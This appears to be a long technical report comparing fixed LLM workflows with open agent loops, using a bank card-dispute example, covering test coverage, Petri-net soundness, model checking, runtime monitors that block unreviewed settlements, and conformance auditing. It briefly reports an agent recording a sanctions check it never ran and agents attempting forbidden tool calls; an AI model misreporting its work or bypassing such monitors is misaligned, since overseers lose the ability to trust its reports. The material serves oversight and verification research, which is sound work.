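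The log also has to be complete. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) reports on experiments whose logs kept the names of the tools but not always their inputs and results. The software had overwritten the logs and left the tool outputs empty for cases where the agent's decision changed between runs, which are the cases an investigator would most want to replay.

Replay can't show how the system would have behaved on a slightly different input. Suppose an agent settled a claim for 400, and an auditor asks whether it would have sent a claim for 4,000 to the manager. The new amount changes the request, so its hash matches nothing in the log, and the system has to call the model live from that point. *AgentRewind* (2026) and Nakajima both support this kind of branching, in which the log supplies everything up to a chosen point and the rest runs live. Nakajima presents it as a way to ask what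 would have happened otherwise, but a single branch shows only one possible outcome. If the agent sends the larger claim to the manager, the reason may be the amount or ordinary variation between runs. The auditor would need many live runs at both amounts to tell.

For the fixed version, the auditor can answer part of the question by reading the code, which sends the claim to the manager whenever the form contains 4,000. Measuring how often the model copies 4,000 correctly from the letter requires live runs.

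## Test coverage of pipelines and of agent trajectories

When developers write a system's steps in code, testers can measure coverage, which is how much of that code their tests have run. Statement coverage is the share of statements that at least one test has run. Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that the tests have reached, counting two outcomes for each yes/no decision. Path coverage is the share of complete routes through the program that the tests have followed.

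### Tests for the fixed dispute workflow

In the card-dispute workflow, a large foreign claim without evidence takes all three detours, so testing it executes every statement. Adding a small local claim with the receipt attached covers the "no" outcome of each decision, so two tests complete branch coverage. Full path coverage takes eight tests, one for each sequence of steps.

The two tests for branch coverage can miss a serious fault. Suppose the manager's review puts a hold on the refund, and a programmer has mistakenly placed the only line that lifts the hold in the document-request step. Both tests pass, because the claim with all three detours has its hold lifted and the claim with no detours never gets one. But a customer with a large local claim and a receipt will never receive the refund. McCabe, a software company that specialises in path analysis, describes a similar fault in which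 one branch adds to a variable and another subtracts from it. A test that takes both branches ends with the original value, so it doesn't reveal the fault.

Basis path testing, which Watson and McCabe (1996) set out in *Structured Testing*, is a stricter criterion. It requires as many tests as the program's cyclomatic complexity, which is the number of decisions plus one if every decision is yes/no. The dispute workflow has three decisions, so it needs four tests, such as one claim with no detours and one claim for each detour alone. Every other path can be formed by adding and subtracting these four, counting how often each uses each link between steps. For example, the path through the manager and the currency check equals the manager-only path plus the currency-only path minus the path with no detours. NIST, the US standards institute, gives a similar calculation for a small program and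 notes that a program can have more than one basis set.

The manager-only test catches the hold that never lifts. But no test in this set takes two detours, so the set misses faults that need two, such as a manager seeing a foreign amount before the system has converted it. Eight tests, one per path, would catch both faults, though they could still miss faults that depend on particular values. If the amounts are all 50 or 5,000, the tests don't check whether a claim for exactly the limit goes to the manager.

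### Counting the agent's sequences

The agent version has six tools and makes up to ten calls. Counting only the names of the tools, in order, the number of possible sequences is

6 + 6² + … + 6¹⁰ = (6¹¹ − 6)/5 = 72,559,410.

At one minute per run, trying each sequence once would take about 138 years. If the code always ends the run once the claim is settled, the number of sequences falls to 14,648,436, which is still far too many to test.

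The count also leaves out the inputs and outputs of each call. An exchange-rate lookup can be for any currency, and a customer can answer a request for a document in any words. Each sequence of tool names therefore corresponds to an unlimited number of different runs.

Testers also can't choose which sequence the agent takes. In the fixed workflow, they can test the currency check by submitting a form with a foreign merchant, but with the agent they can only write a claim and see what the model does with it. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) describes a system in which one agent should hand over to another when a user prefers Spanish. The first agent answered three differently worded requests itself, and only the fourth wording produced the handover.

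### Where the contrast is weaker

The fixed workflow has eight paths because it contains no open-ended loop, but many fixed workflows contain one. Suppose the bank's code repeats the document request until the customer sends a readable receipt. One path then has one request, another has two, and so on without limit, so no set of tests can cover them all. Two tests can still reach full branch coverage if the first receipt in one of them is unreadable. A cap on the number of requests makes the number of paths finite again, as the ten-call limit does for the agent.

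Branch coverage is even easier to reach for a simple agent loop, whose code has one main branch point, where it checks whether the model has requested a tool or finished. A single run with one tool call and a final answer exercises both outcomes, so the loop reaches 100% branch coverage even though the tests have covered very few of the choices the model could make.

The same gap exists in the steps of a fixed workflow that a model performs. Eight tests with neatly typed letters can cover every path without testing whether the model reads "4.000" in a German customer's letter as four thousand or as four.

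An agent's runs vary less in practice than the figure of 72 million suggests. Schabert and Peters saw only a handful of distinct sequences per procedure from their most capable model. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) analysed twelve public collections of agent runs, each with 6 to 42 kinds of step. Knowing the previous step removed 51% to 68% of the uncertainty (entropy) about the next one. They turned each collection into a map with one state for each kind of step and an arrow for each pair of steps that occurred in succession. The maps had 7 to 43 states and covered nearly all the steps in runs that weren't used to build them.

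Pairs of steps give testers something they can realistically cover. The dispute agent has only 6 × 6 = 36 ordered pairs of tools. If there are r possible pairs and each appears in a run with probability at least p, then the chance that N independent runs miss at least one pair is at most

r(1 − p)ᴺ.

Cho and colleagues calculate that, for a coding agent with 51 pairs that each appear in at least 1% of runs, about 693 runs would have a 95% chance of including every pair.

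However, a pair doesn't record earlier steps. Settling a claim straight after an exchange-rate lookup counts as the same pair whether or not a manager approved the claim earlier. The maps also leave out most pairs that occurred only once. This makes sense for predicting an agent's usual behaviour, but a tester may care most about the one run in which the agent did something strange.

### Combinations of a few factors

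Testers can also vary the inputs systematically instead of covering paths. NIST research that began in 1999 examined how many conditions must coincide for a program to fail. In NIST's example of a two-factor fault, a program fails when altitude is zero and volume is below 2.2. *Combinatorial Software Testing*, an article by Kuhn and colleagues in LogiGear Magazine, reports that single values, such as an overlong file name, caused roughly 40% of a web server's failures, and pairs of values caused another 30%. Three or fewer factors accounted for almost 90%. NIST's *Our Research Program* gives a maximum of six factors across thousands of failure reports.

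This makes covering arrays useful. A covering array is a table of tests in which, for any t factors, every combination of their values appears at least once. For the three yes/no facts in the dispute workflow, four claims cover all pairs: one with no detours, and one for each combination of two detours. These claims expose the hold that never lifts and the unconverted foreign amount, but they would miss a fault that appears only when a claim takes all three detours. The reduction in tests grows quickly with more factors. Twenty factors with five values each have about 95 trillion combinations, yet *Combinatorial Testing*, a reference chapter, notes that as few as 45 tests can cover every pair.

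The method works for either version of the dispute system, since both receive the same claims. Testers could vary the amount, country, evidence, language and number of earlier disputes without knowing what the agent will do. But NIST counted failures in conventional software, so its results don't establish that language models fail on equally simple combinations. Testers also need to run each row of the table several times with a model, because one success may be luck. The guarantee also depends on how testers divide the inputs into factors, as *M³-Test* (2026) points out. If nobody listed phrasing as a factor, the array doesn't ensure that the tests will include an unusual turn of phrase that makes the model fail.

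### Simulated customers

Testers often have a second model play the customer, as in τ-bench. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual scoring method for these conversations, which compares the final database with the intended result. Many different sequences of actions can then count as correct, including some that skip a mandatory check.

A simulated customer can test such checks directly. *AdaT²* (2026) gives the example of a banking agent that may change an account only after the customer correctly supplies two of four details: date of birth, email, phone number and address. A good test would supply one correct detail and one wrong one. *AdaT²* infers such conditions from the agent's replies, since agents often explain why they refused a request.

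In *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) first have a simulated customer explore the agent. Their software groups the agent's replies into activities, such as "request confirmation", and records which activity follows which. For an airline agent, this gave 46 activities and 54 transitions. A model then writes a test for each activity, for instance by answering "yes" before the agent has asked whether to cancel a booking. Across four agents, the tests reached an average of 38.8 to 46.0 distinct boundaries (points where the agent should check something before proceeding). Without the instruction to target each activity, they reached 2.0 to 7.0 fewer. The simulated customer can only find activities that come up in conversation, so it would miss a forbidden tool call that leaves no sign in the chat.

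### What to count instead of paths

Every coverage measure needs a list of things to cover. Researchers can take that list from the code of a fixed workflow, but for an agent they have to find it elsewhere. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) still describes defining adequate coverage of trajectories (the records of what agents did in each run) as an open problem.

Kahani and Bagherzadeh base test coverage on what developers declare when they set up a multi-agent system, namely which agents exist, which tools each may or may not use, and which agents can hand work to one another. An agent may avoid a forbidden tool only because no test gave it a reason to use it, so they count a restriction as tested only when the log contains explicit evidence, such as a refused or attempted call. For ten small systems, a model had up to five tries to write a request that would trigger each declared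 item. Its requests triggered 45 of 65 permitted tool uses, 31 of 41 handovers, and attempts at 23 of 248 forbidden calls. These results come from single runs with one older model, GPT-4.1 mini, and the test software couldn't call some of the missed tools in the ordinary way.

*Skill Coverage* (Tan, Huang and Sun, 2026) measures coverage against the written instructions that agents receive. It rewrites each instruction as a condition and a required behaviour. For the dispute agent, one might be "When the amount is over the limit, the agent shall send the case to a manager." A run covers this instruction only if the amount is over the limit, and it then passes or fails depending on what the agent did. On an existing benchmark, runs covered only 39% to 46% of the instructions on average. An agent could therefore score well on that benchmark with most of its instructions untested.

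Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, combines five measures: the shares of tools, decision paths, extreme input values and supported models that the tests have covered, plus a score for how many different states the agent has been in. Nobody knows the total number of paths, so Bhardwaj estimates it with a formula from ecology that researchers use to estimate how many species they haven't yet seen. If tests have revealed d distinct paths, of which f₁ appeared exactly once and f₂ exactly twice, the estimated total is

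d + f₁²/(2f₂).

Suppose 200 runs of the dispute agent produce 20 different sequences, of which eight appear once and four appear twice. The estimated total is 20 + 64/8 = 28 sequences, so the tests have covered about 71% of them. Many sequences seen only once suggest that more remain undiscovered. The estimate applies only to the kinds of claims tested, and a new kind could lead to sequences it doesn't include.

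### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

Even for ordinary programs, coverage does not reliably predict how many faults the tests will find. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) cites Inozemtseva and Holmes, who found no strong correlation between coverage and faults found after accounting for the number of tests. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) reports that, for tests written by language models, higher coverage often went with finding more real bugs when the original code was correct and the tests guarded against later changes. When the code might already be faulty, coverage no longer predicted how many bugs the tests found. In the dispute workflow, a test written from the faulty code could easily treat the permanent hold as the expected result.

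The most detailed evidence on agents comes from *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026), which studied the harness, the ordinary code around the model, in ten widely used agents. On average, the developers' tests exercised 41% of the branches that depend on the model's output. The share ranged from 7% for RD-Agent to 83% for Kimi Code. In a sample of 700 decisions, the tests exercised every outcome for half of those that enforce a policy, but only 14% of those that control the agents' next steps.

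Xiong and colleagues then planted small faults in this code and counted how many the tests caught, a technique called mutation testing. The tests caught 34% on average. About 38% of the faults were in code that no test ran, and another 26% were in code that tests ran without detecting the fault. Higher coverage could help catch the 38%, but catching the 26% requires tests that check the results better.

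They also built a test generator that raised branch coverage by 25 percentage points on average, nearly twice the gain of the best existing tools. It found 43 of 250 past bugs, compared with 2 for the existing tools. This improvement can't be credited to coverage alone, because the generator also had help constructing realistic model replies and tool inputs. Without that help, it found only 15 bugs. Even the full version missed more than four in five of the bugs, although the researchers had told it which functions contained them.

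These tests use scripted model replies, so they are repeatable. Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026) of BMW and Amazon Web Services recommend the same approach in *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*. They record what the agent does, replace the model with scripted replies, and check the results automatically. A bank could script a reply that tries to settle a large claim without a manager and confirm that the code blocks it. Scripted replies make the code around an agent as testable as a fixed workflow, but they can't show how often the real model would attempt such a settlement.

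The evidence for the other agent criteria is weaker. Kahani and Bagherzadeh did not test whether higher coverage finds more faults. Bhardwaj asserts that it does, but the supporting experiments report tokens, cost and response times. Tan and colleagues used their results to decide which violated instructions to emphasise, and 16.0% of the failed tasks then succeeded within three new attempts, though some might have succeeded on a rerun without the added emphasis.

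Keren and colleagues generated new benchmark tasks from a wide range of tool sequences and more than doubled the number of distinct tool combinations. Gemini 3 Flash's success rates fell from 82–94% to 28–61%. But they also made the simulated customers vaguer and less cooperative and added misleading database records, so the drop can't be attributed to broader coverage alone.

*Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, 2026) reports a more direct benefit from measuring how well tests cover the requirements in a prompt. Using this measure to guide test generation uncovered over 30% more faults than using code coverage. However, the faults were in programs that models had written from the prompts, not in the behaviour of agents.

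Measuring coverage inside the model has been of little help so far. Researchers have measured which of a neural network's neurons a test set activates, but *RACC* (2026) describes these measures as impractical for networks as large as language models. *M³-Test* cites evidence that tests with higher neuron coverage don't necessarily find more defects.

### How many clean runs are enough

Statistical testing avoids the need for a list of paths. Testers run the system on a sample of cases and estimate how often it fails. If it fails with probability p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

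(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

If n runs produce no failures, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. This rule of three comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for the failure rate p, using the fact that ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Testers therefore need about 300 clean runs to support a limit of 1%, and about 3,000 for 0.1%. With one failure in n runs, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

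The rule applies to both versions of the dispute system, but the fixed version takes less work to test this way. Testers can check its eight paths separately and run 3,000 letters through the one model step that reads them. Each of the agent's 3,000 test runs has to cover a whole case, with several model calls and perhaps a simulated customer.

Detecting that an update has made an agent worse is also expensive. Bhardwaj calculates that reliably detecting a drop in the success rate from 90% to 80% takes about 100 runs per scenario. For 50 scenarios, that is 5,000 runs, which would cost $25,000 to $75,000 at $5 to $15 per run. Stopping as soon as the evidence is clear would reduce the average to about 34 runs per scenario if the success rate had dropped to 80%, and to about 52 if it hadn't.

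All these figures hold only if the tests resemble actual use. If foreign claims make up 5% of a bank's disputes and the agent gets every one wrong, it fails on 5% of cases, yet 3,000 runs on local claims without a failure would seem to support a limit of 0.1%. Running one letter 3,000 times would be worse, since it would only bound the failure rate on that letter. Deliberately difficult tests make the failure rate look too high. *Agent-Testing Agent* (2025), for example, describes a simulated user that steers each new conversation towards the tested agent's weakest points. This is a good way to find faults, but the failure rate in those conversations doesn't show how often ordinary customers will encounter a fault.

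## What can be proved about state machines and agent loops

A proof covers every run of a system, including untested ones, whereas a statistical test can only put a probable upper limit on how often the system fails. To prove something about the order of a program's steps, engineers describe the program as a state machine, which is a list of the situations it can be in (its states) and the moves it can make from each. If the list is finite and short enough, a computer can examine all of it.

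### The dispute workflow as a net

Workflow researchers often draw such machines as Petri nets, which Carl Adam Petri invented in the 1960s. A Petri net has places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which move them. A transition can fire when every place with an arrow into it holds a token. When it fires, it removes one token from each of those places and adds one to each place its own arrows lead to. *The Application of Petri Nets to Workflow Management* (van der Aalst, 1998) defines a workflow net as a Petri net with one start place and one end place, where every other place and transition is on a path from the start to the end. A token in the start place represents a new case, such as a customer's claim.

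The fixed card-dispute workflow becomes a net with six places: "start", "form ready", "amount checked", "merchant checked", "evidence checked" and "end". Reading the letter moves the token from "start" to "form ready". Two transitions lead from there to "amount checked", one through the manager's review and one directly. The merchant and evidence decisions also have two transitions each, and settlement moves the token to "end".

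Van der Aalst calls a workflow net sound if it meets three requirements:

1. From every state that a run can reach, the run can still finish.
2. When a token arrives at the end, all other places are empty.
3. Every transition can fire in at least one run.

Each transition in the dispute net removes one token and adds one, so there is always exactly one token and the net has six states. Every place except the end has a transition leading onward, so a run can always finish. With only one token, none can be left over when it does. Every run passes through all six places, so each of the eight transitions can fire in some run. The net is therefore sound. With twenty yes/no decisions instead of three, it would have over a million paths but only 23 states, so this check can take far less work than testing every path.

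Now suppose the bank decides to close a claim as soon as it asks the customer for a document, and to open a new case if the document arrives. A programmer adds an arrow from the document request to "end" but forgets to remove the old arrow to "evidence checked". The document request now puts one token at "end" and another at "evidence checked". A checker that follows every possible move will reach this state, which breaks the second requirement because the bank has closed the claim while its settlement is still pending. If settlement then fires, "end" holds two tokens and no transition can remove the extra one, so the first requirement fails too. The checker can print the steps that led there, so the programmer can find the leftover arrow.

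If the net records whether a hold is in place, the same search would find the hold that never lifts, which the two branch-coverage tests missed. After a large local claim with a receipt, the token would reach "evidence checked" and settlement could never fire.

Designers make such mistakes often. *Soundness of Workflow Nets* (van der Aalst, van Hee and colleagues, 2011) cites a study of more than 2,000 business process models, at least 10% of which had errors. Among 604 reference models from the software company SAP, 20.9% were flawed. In some of these, the designers had confused a job vacancy with the applications for it, so the process got stuck when several people applied for the same position. Writing the steps down in advance lets a program find this kind of error before anyone runs them, but it doesn't prevent the error.

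*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) applies these checks to workflows built with four common agent frameworks. The tool extracts the graph of steps from the developer's code and looks for dead ends, unreachable exits and loops with no way out. It found structural defects in 5 of 18 workflows, but the researchers had written the workflows themselves and included typical faults, so the result doesn't show how common the defects are in practice. Checking an artificial graph with 5,000 steps took about a tenth of a second.

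Some nets are much harder to check. Blondin, Mazowiecki and Offtermatt proved in *The complexity of soundness in workflow nets* (2022) that deciding soundness is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory required can grow exponentially with the size of the net. Van der Aalst considered checking soundness manageable in practice because most workflows had fewer than 100 tasks and 200,000 states. Van der Aalst and colleagues proved that soundness becomes undecidable when nets can include a cancel step that empties several places at once, so no algorithm can give the right answer for every such net. This result applies to nets in which tokens can pile up without limit. If a workflow with a cancel step has finitely many states, a computer can still search them all.

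### Safety, liveness and searching every state

Engineers can check any workflow for soundness without knowing what it is for. A bank also has its own requirements, which can be safety or liveness properties. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as settling a claim over the limit before a manager has reviewed it. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as every customer getting a decision.

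A finite record can prove that a run broke a safety property, such as "no settlement without review", because nothing that happens later can undo an unreviewed settlement. It can't prove that a run broke a liveness property, such as "a decision is eventually made", because the decision might still come. Adding a deadline turns this liveness property into a safety property, because a run breaks the rule "a decision within 30 days" once 30 days pass without one. Alpern and Schneider (1985) showed in *Defining liveness* that every property of a program's runs combines a safety property and a liveness property.

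Model checking tests such rules by exploring every state:

1. The checker starts from the initial state and works out every state that one step can lead to.
2. It does the same for each new state until no new ones appear.
3. It tests the rule in every state. If the rule fails somewhere, the checker traces the steps back to the start and reports them as a counterexample.

When a rule depends on the past, each state also has to record the relevant history, such as whether a manager has reviewed the claim.

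To check liveness, the checker looks for loops in which a run could stay forever. It finds one in the variant of the dispute workflow that repeats the document request until the customer sends a readable receipt. The variant is still sound, because a readable receipt can always arrive. Proving that it will finish requires a further assumption, fairness, which here means that the customer won't send unreadable receipts forever. Van der Aalst considers fairness a reasonable assumption for business processes, but the bank could avoid relying on it by capping the number of requests.

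### Letting the model return anything

It is possible to prove things about a workflow that uses a language model, even though nobody can write down exactly how the model will read a letter. Van der Aalst faced the same problem with human staff. He treated every decision as a free choice among the possible outcomes, because a model of how an employee decides would be incomplete and, if wrong, could hide errors in the workflow.

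In the dispute workflow, the checker can assume that the reading step returns any of the eight combinations of the three yes/no facts. The amount could be any number, but the code only compares it with the limit, so two cases are enough. After the reading step, the claim can be in any of five positions with any of eight forms, which makes 41 states including the start. The review rule applies only to the four forms that put the amount over the limit, and for those the code always goes through the manager's review before settlement. The workflow therefore never settles a claim whose form puts the amount over the limit without a review, whichever model the bank uses and whatever that model replies.

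This proof depends on the model's reply being one of the allowed values. If the model writes "about four hundred" in the amount field, the code has to reject the reply or pass it to a person, and the checker has to cover that branch.

The actual model will give only some of the replies that the checker covered. That doesn't matter for a safety property, because removing possible runs can't create a bad one. Van der Aalst makes the same claim for soundness as a whole, but the third requirement is an exception. If the model never reports a foreign merchant, the currency check never runs, even though the net allows it.

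A checker that ignores what the decisions depend on can also raise false alarms. To find routes that avoid human review, Xavier and colleagues remove every review step from the graph and check whether a run can still reach a sensitive tool. In the dispute workflow, a run could still reach settlement by the direct route for small claims, so their checker would report a problem even though the bank intended that route. The 41-state version avoids this false alarm because each state records whether the amount is over the limit. Xavier and colleagues didn't measure how often such false alarms occur.

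### The agent loop as a machine

The agent version of the dispute system is also a finite machine if the machine records only tool names, because the agent has six tools and a limit of ten calls. A machine that counts calls needs eleven states. In each of the first ten states, the model can call any of the six tools or finish. A checker can easily prove that the agent never uses a seventh tool or makes an eleventh call. If the code ends each run at settlement, the checker can also prove that no run settles a claim twice. These guarantees are useful because, for example, an agent without a tool for closing accounts can't close one.

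However, the rule about the manager's review fails, with a one-step counterexample in which the agent's first call settles a large claim. Assuming that the model could return anything made the proof for the fixed workflow stronger, because the reply was only a value for the code to act on. In the agent loop, the reply is the next step, so the same assumption allows the steps to occur in almost any order. The counterexample shows that nothing in the program prevents the model from settling first, not that a real model is likely to do so.

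If the agent can also write and run its own programs, you can tell very little from the tool's name about what a call will do. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, states that if some programs have a given property of behavior and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly check for that property in every program.

No checker can always tell whether a program will ever issue a refund. If one could, it could also tell whether any program will ever finish, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can do. An instruction that issues a refund can be added to the end of any program that has no access to the refund system. The new program issues a refund exactly when the original one finishes, so checking it for refunds would reveal whether the original finishes.

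Despite the theorem, engineers can still prove that a particular program is safe. They can also build a checker that never approves an unsafe program, as long as it sometimes rejects safe ones. The theorem doesn't apply to features of a program's text, such as whether it contains a loop. Engineers can also run a program without access to the refund system, which guarantees that it can't issue a refund, so nobody has to analyse the program to rule that out. The theorem concerns programs with unlimited memory. Real computers have a finite number of states, but a single megabyte of memory has 2^8,000,000 of them, far too many to search. A fixed workflow faces the same limits if one of its steps runs arbitrary code.

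### Checking each action before it runs

An agent's tool calls pass through ordinary code before they take effect, so that code can enforce rules even when nobody can predict what the agent will request. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if all it can do is watch a program's steps and stop the program before a forbidden one. He proved that they must all be safety properties, for three reasons:

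- The monitor sees only one run, so the rule has to judge each run on its own.
- The monitor can't see the future, so once a run has become unacceptable, no later step can be allowed to make it acceptable again.
- The monitor has to act at some definite point, so every violation must show up after a finite number of steps.

A liveness property has no such point, because the good thing could still happen later, and stopping the program wouldn't make it happen. In one of Schneider's examples, a customer pays for a service. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else before providing the service, but it can't guarantee the service, because the seller may do nothing.

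A monitor can't even enforce every safety property. For example, it can't enforce a maximum waiting time in seconds, because time keeps passing after it stops the program. It can enforce a maximum number of program steps. Later work showed that monitors that can also insert or suppress actions can enforce some rules that aren't safety properties.

The rule about the manager's review suits a monitor well. Suppose the limit is 1,000 and the bank puts a monitor in front of the settlement tool. For each claim, the monitor stores whether a manager has reviewed it. The value starts as "no" and changes to "yes" only when the manager's own system reports a completed review. If the agent asks to settle a claim for more than 1,000 while the value is "no", the monitor refuses. A claim for 4,000 might go as follows.

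| Call | The model's request | Reviewed so far? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up the transaction | No | Runs |
| 2 | Settle for 4,000 | No | Refused |
| 3 | Send the case to a manager | No | Runs, and the manager completes the review |
| 4 | Settle for 4,000 | Yes | Runs |

The invariant is that every settlement over the limit comes after a review. It holds before the first call, because the agent hasn't settled anything yet. Suppose it holds after some number of calls. The next request can break it only if it is a settlement over the limit, and the monitor lets such a settlement run only after a review. The invariant therefore holds after every call, for any model and any order of requests, even without the ten-call limit.

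The proof relies on conditions that Schneider sets for any monitor. The monitor must see every relevant step, be able to stop the program, and be protected from interference by the program. If these conditions hold, the agent version gives the same guarantee on this rule as the fixed workflow. The bank could also add the monitor to the fixed workflow, where it would stop an unreviewed payment of 4,000 even if the form gave the amount as 400.

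### Systems that enforce rules on agents

Many defences check one tool call at a time. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) argues that this isn't enough when each call looks ordinary but the sequence is harmful. Checking a sequence requires a record of the run and a rule about the order of calls.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents a system of this kind called Agent-C. Developers write rules using terms such as "Before" and "After", for example that a customer must log in before the agent opens their records. While the model is still writing a tool call, Agent-C checks the call against the rules and the run so far. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) report that Agent-C raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 77.4% to 100%. The 100% figures mostly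 confirm that the enforcement works as designed. The rise in GPT-5's task completion score, from 66.1% to 70.6%, is more informative. Dantas and colleagues attribute this rise to Agent-C replacing a forbidden call with a permitted one instead of only blocking it.

The review also covers AgentSpec, which lets developers attach rules to an agent's actions. It prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents and eliminated hazardous actions by agents that control physical devices. Checking each rule took milliseconds. VeriGuard combines proof with monitoring. It verifies a policy before the agent starts, then checks the agent's actions against that policy during the run.

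Other systems estimate how likely an agent is to break a rule. *ProbGuard* (2025) learns a Markov chain from records of past runs, which is a state machine with a probability on each move. Suppose that when the dispute agent has a large unreviewed claim, it next sends the case to a manager 80% of the time, looks something up and returns to the same state 15% of the time, and tries to settle 5% of the time. The probability p that it will eventually try to settle without a review satisfies

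p = 0.05 + 0.15p,

so p = 0.05/0.85, or about 5.9%. The bank could set a threshold at which the system alerts a person. *ProbGuard* also calculates how many past runs it needs to keep the error in such an estimate below a chosen size, with a chosen level of confidence. However, this guarantee assumes that the agent really behaves like a Markov chain, so each state must include everything from the past that affects the next move. The estimates also become unreliable if a new model or a new kind of claim changes the agent's behaviour.

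Dantas and colleagues report that ProbGuard warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds in advance in autonomous driving tests, without false alarms. In tests with household agents, it reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37%, and the agents still completed 80.4% of their tasks.

Completion rates matter because a monitor that refuses every action satisfies every safety property. Dantas and colleagues therefore favour the safe success rate, the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly without breaking a rule. In one study of customer-service tasks with two small open-weight models, a monitor blocked the great majority of forbidden actions, but the agents' safe success rates were very low. No other group has repeated that experiment, and Agent-C's results show that enforcement doesn't always reduce task completion. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of seven of the field's nine main claims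 as "Very Low", including those about 100% compliance and early warnings, mostly because each rests on one or two studies in narrow settings.

The rules can also be wrong. Schneider points out that a ban on sending messages after reading a file works only if the formal definition of "send" covers every operation that sends a message. Language models can help write formal descriptions, but they can get the meaning wrong. Dantas and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4o, an older model, translated planning problems into a formal language. Its translations were grammatically valid 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. A checker that uses a wrong translation can report that an unsafe plan is safe.

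### Right order, wrong judgement

In both designs, a proof about the order of steps doesn't show that the model's judgement within a step is right. A workflow that followed the correct order but rejected every claim would still pass all the soundness checks. If the model misreads 4,000 as 400 in the fixed workflow, the 41-state proof remains valid because it concerns the amount on the form. In the agent version, the monitor can ensure that a manager reviews a large claim before settlement, but it can't check whether the agent gave the manager an accurate account of the customer's letter.

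## What an auditor can reconstruct

Proofs and monitors limit what a system can do in future runs, while an auditor examines a run that is already over, often months later and without having helped to build the system. A system is auditable if such an outsider can establish from its records what it did, which version did it, what information it had, who authorised the action, and whether the action followed the rules.

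All five concern events, not the system's reasons for acting. Ordinary software can record that a refund of 1,800 left the bank at 10:42, but the reason for the refund has to come from the model that requested it, and the model's explanation may be inaccurate.

### One claim, two records

Suppose a customer disputes a payment of 1,800 to a foreign merchant and attaches the receipt. The bank requires a manager's review for amounts above 1,000. The fixed workflow reads the letter, gets the manager's review, runs the currency check and settles the dispute. The agent looks up the transaction, checks the exchange rate, sends the case to the manager and settles the dispute. The agent also has a tool for reading the customer's earlier disputes, but doesn't use it.

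| The auditor's question | Fixed workflow | Open agent loop |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Four step records, each with the step's input, action and result | Four tool calls, each with its inputs and result |
| Which version? | The code, plus the model and prompt that read the letter | The model, prompt, tool definitions and written policy |
| What information? | The letter, the completed form and the exchange rate | The letter, the policy and everything the tools returned |
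| Whose authority? | The manager's approval, under a staff number | The manager's approval, under a staff number |
| Did it follow the rules? | Compare the steps with the path that the code prescribes for this form | Check the calls against the policy, then judge the choices that the policy left open |

The agent's record can be as complete as the workflow's on the first four questions. The designs differ on the last one.

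The reliability of a record also depends on its source. In Schabert and Peters's experiment, the model supplied the results in its own step records, so they could include a sanctions check that it never ran. An auditor needs both those records and the log of tool calls that the surrounding software keeps, which would show that the check was missing.

An auditor could find ungrounded answers in the tool-call logs of agents that had the whole procedure in the prompt, as Schabert and Peters did in their experiment. This suggests that an auditor can verify compliance even when one procedure produces dozens of different paths, though Schabert and Peters argue the opposite. Step records also show where in the procedure a problem occurred, because each record belongs to a particular step. Using these records, Schabert and Peters repaired one faulty procedure in under a minute.

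### Scoring a record against the prescribed path

Conformance checking is a set of methods for comparing what a process did with what it should have done. It belongs to process mining, the study of business processes through their event logs. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) describes its two inputs as a log of real cases and a model of the intended process, and names three main groups of techniques:

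- Rule-based techniques test each case against separate rules, such as "review before settlement".
- Token replay runs the logged events through a Petri net and counts the tokens that are missing or left over.
- Alignments match each logged case, step by step, with the closest path that the model allows.

*Computational Complexity of Alignments* (2026) calls alignments the state of the art. *A Privacy-Preserving Approach to Conformance Checking* (2026) defines the three kinds of move that make up an alignment. A synchronous move pairs a logged event with a matching step in the model. A log move is an event that the model doesn't allow at that point, and a model move is a prescribed step with no matching event. The best alignment has the fewest log and model moves.

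Suppose the fixed workflow crashes while handling the claim for 1,800, and an employee restarts it by hand at the wrong point. The log then contains one reading of the letter, one currency check and two settlements.

| Log | Prescribed path | Move |
|---|---|---|
| Read letter | Read letter | Synchronous |
| (nothing) | Manager's review | Model move |
| Currency check | Currency check | Synchronous |
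| Settlement | Settlement | Synchronous |
| Settlement | (nothing) | Log move |

The alignment has two deviations. A common fitness score compares this number with the worst case, in which nothing matches and every logged event and every prescribed step counts as a deviation:

fitness = 1 − (deviations in the best alignment) / (logged events + prescribed steps) = 1 − 2/(4 + 4) = 0.75.

A perfect match scores 1. The checker has to use the amount on the form to pick the right path. If it checked only the order of steps, it would match this log to the path for a small foreign claim, which has no manager's review, and would report only the second settlement.

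Average fitness can be high despite a serious deviation. If 99 other claims match perfectly, the average is 0.9975, even though the bank refunded a large claim twice without a review. Auditors therefore need the list of deviations as well as the score. They can also penalize a missing review more heavily than, say, a repeated lookup.

Code normally forces the steps into the right order, so a perfect conformance score mostly confirms that the bank ran the approved code and that nobody bypassed it. It wouldn't reveal a misread amount. A deviation also isn't always a fault. *Computational Complexity of Alignments* notes that conformance checking can also uncover good practices that the process's designers didn't anticipate.

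### Judging the choices an agent made
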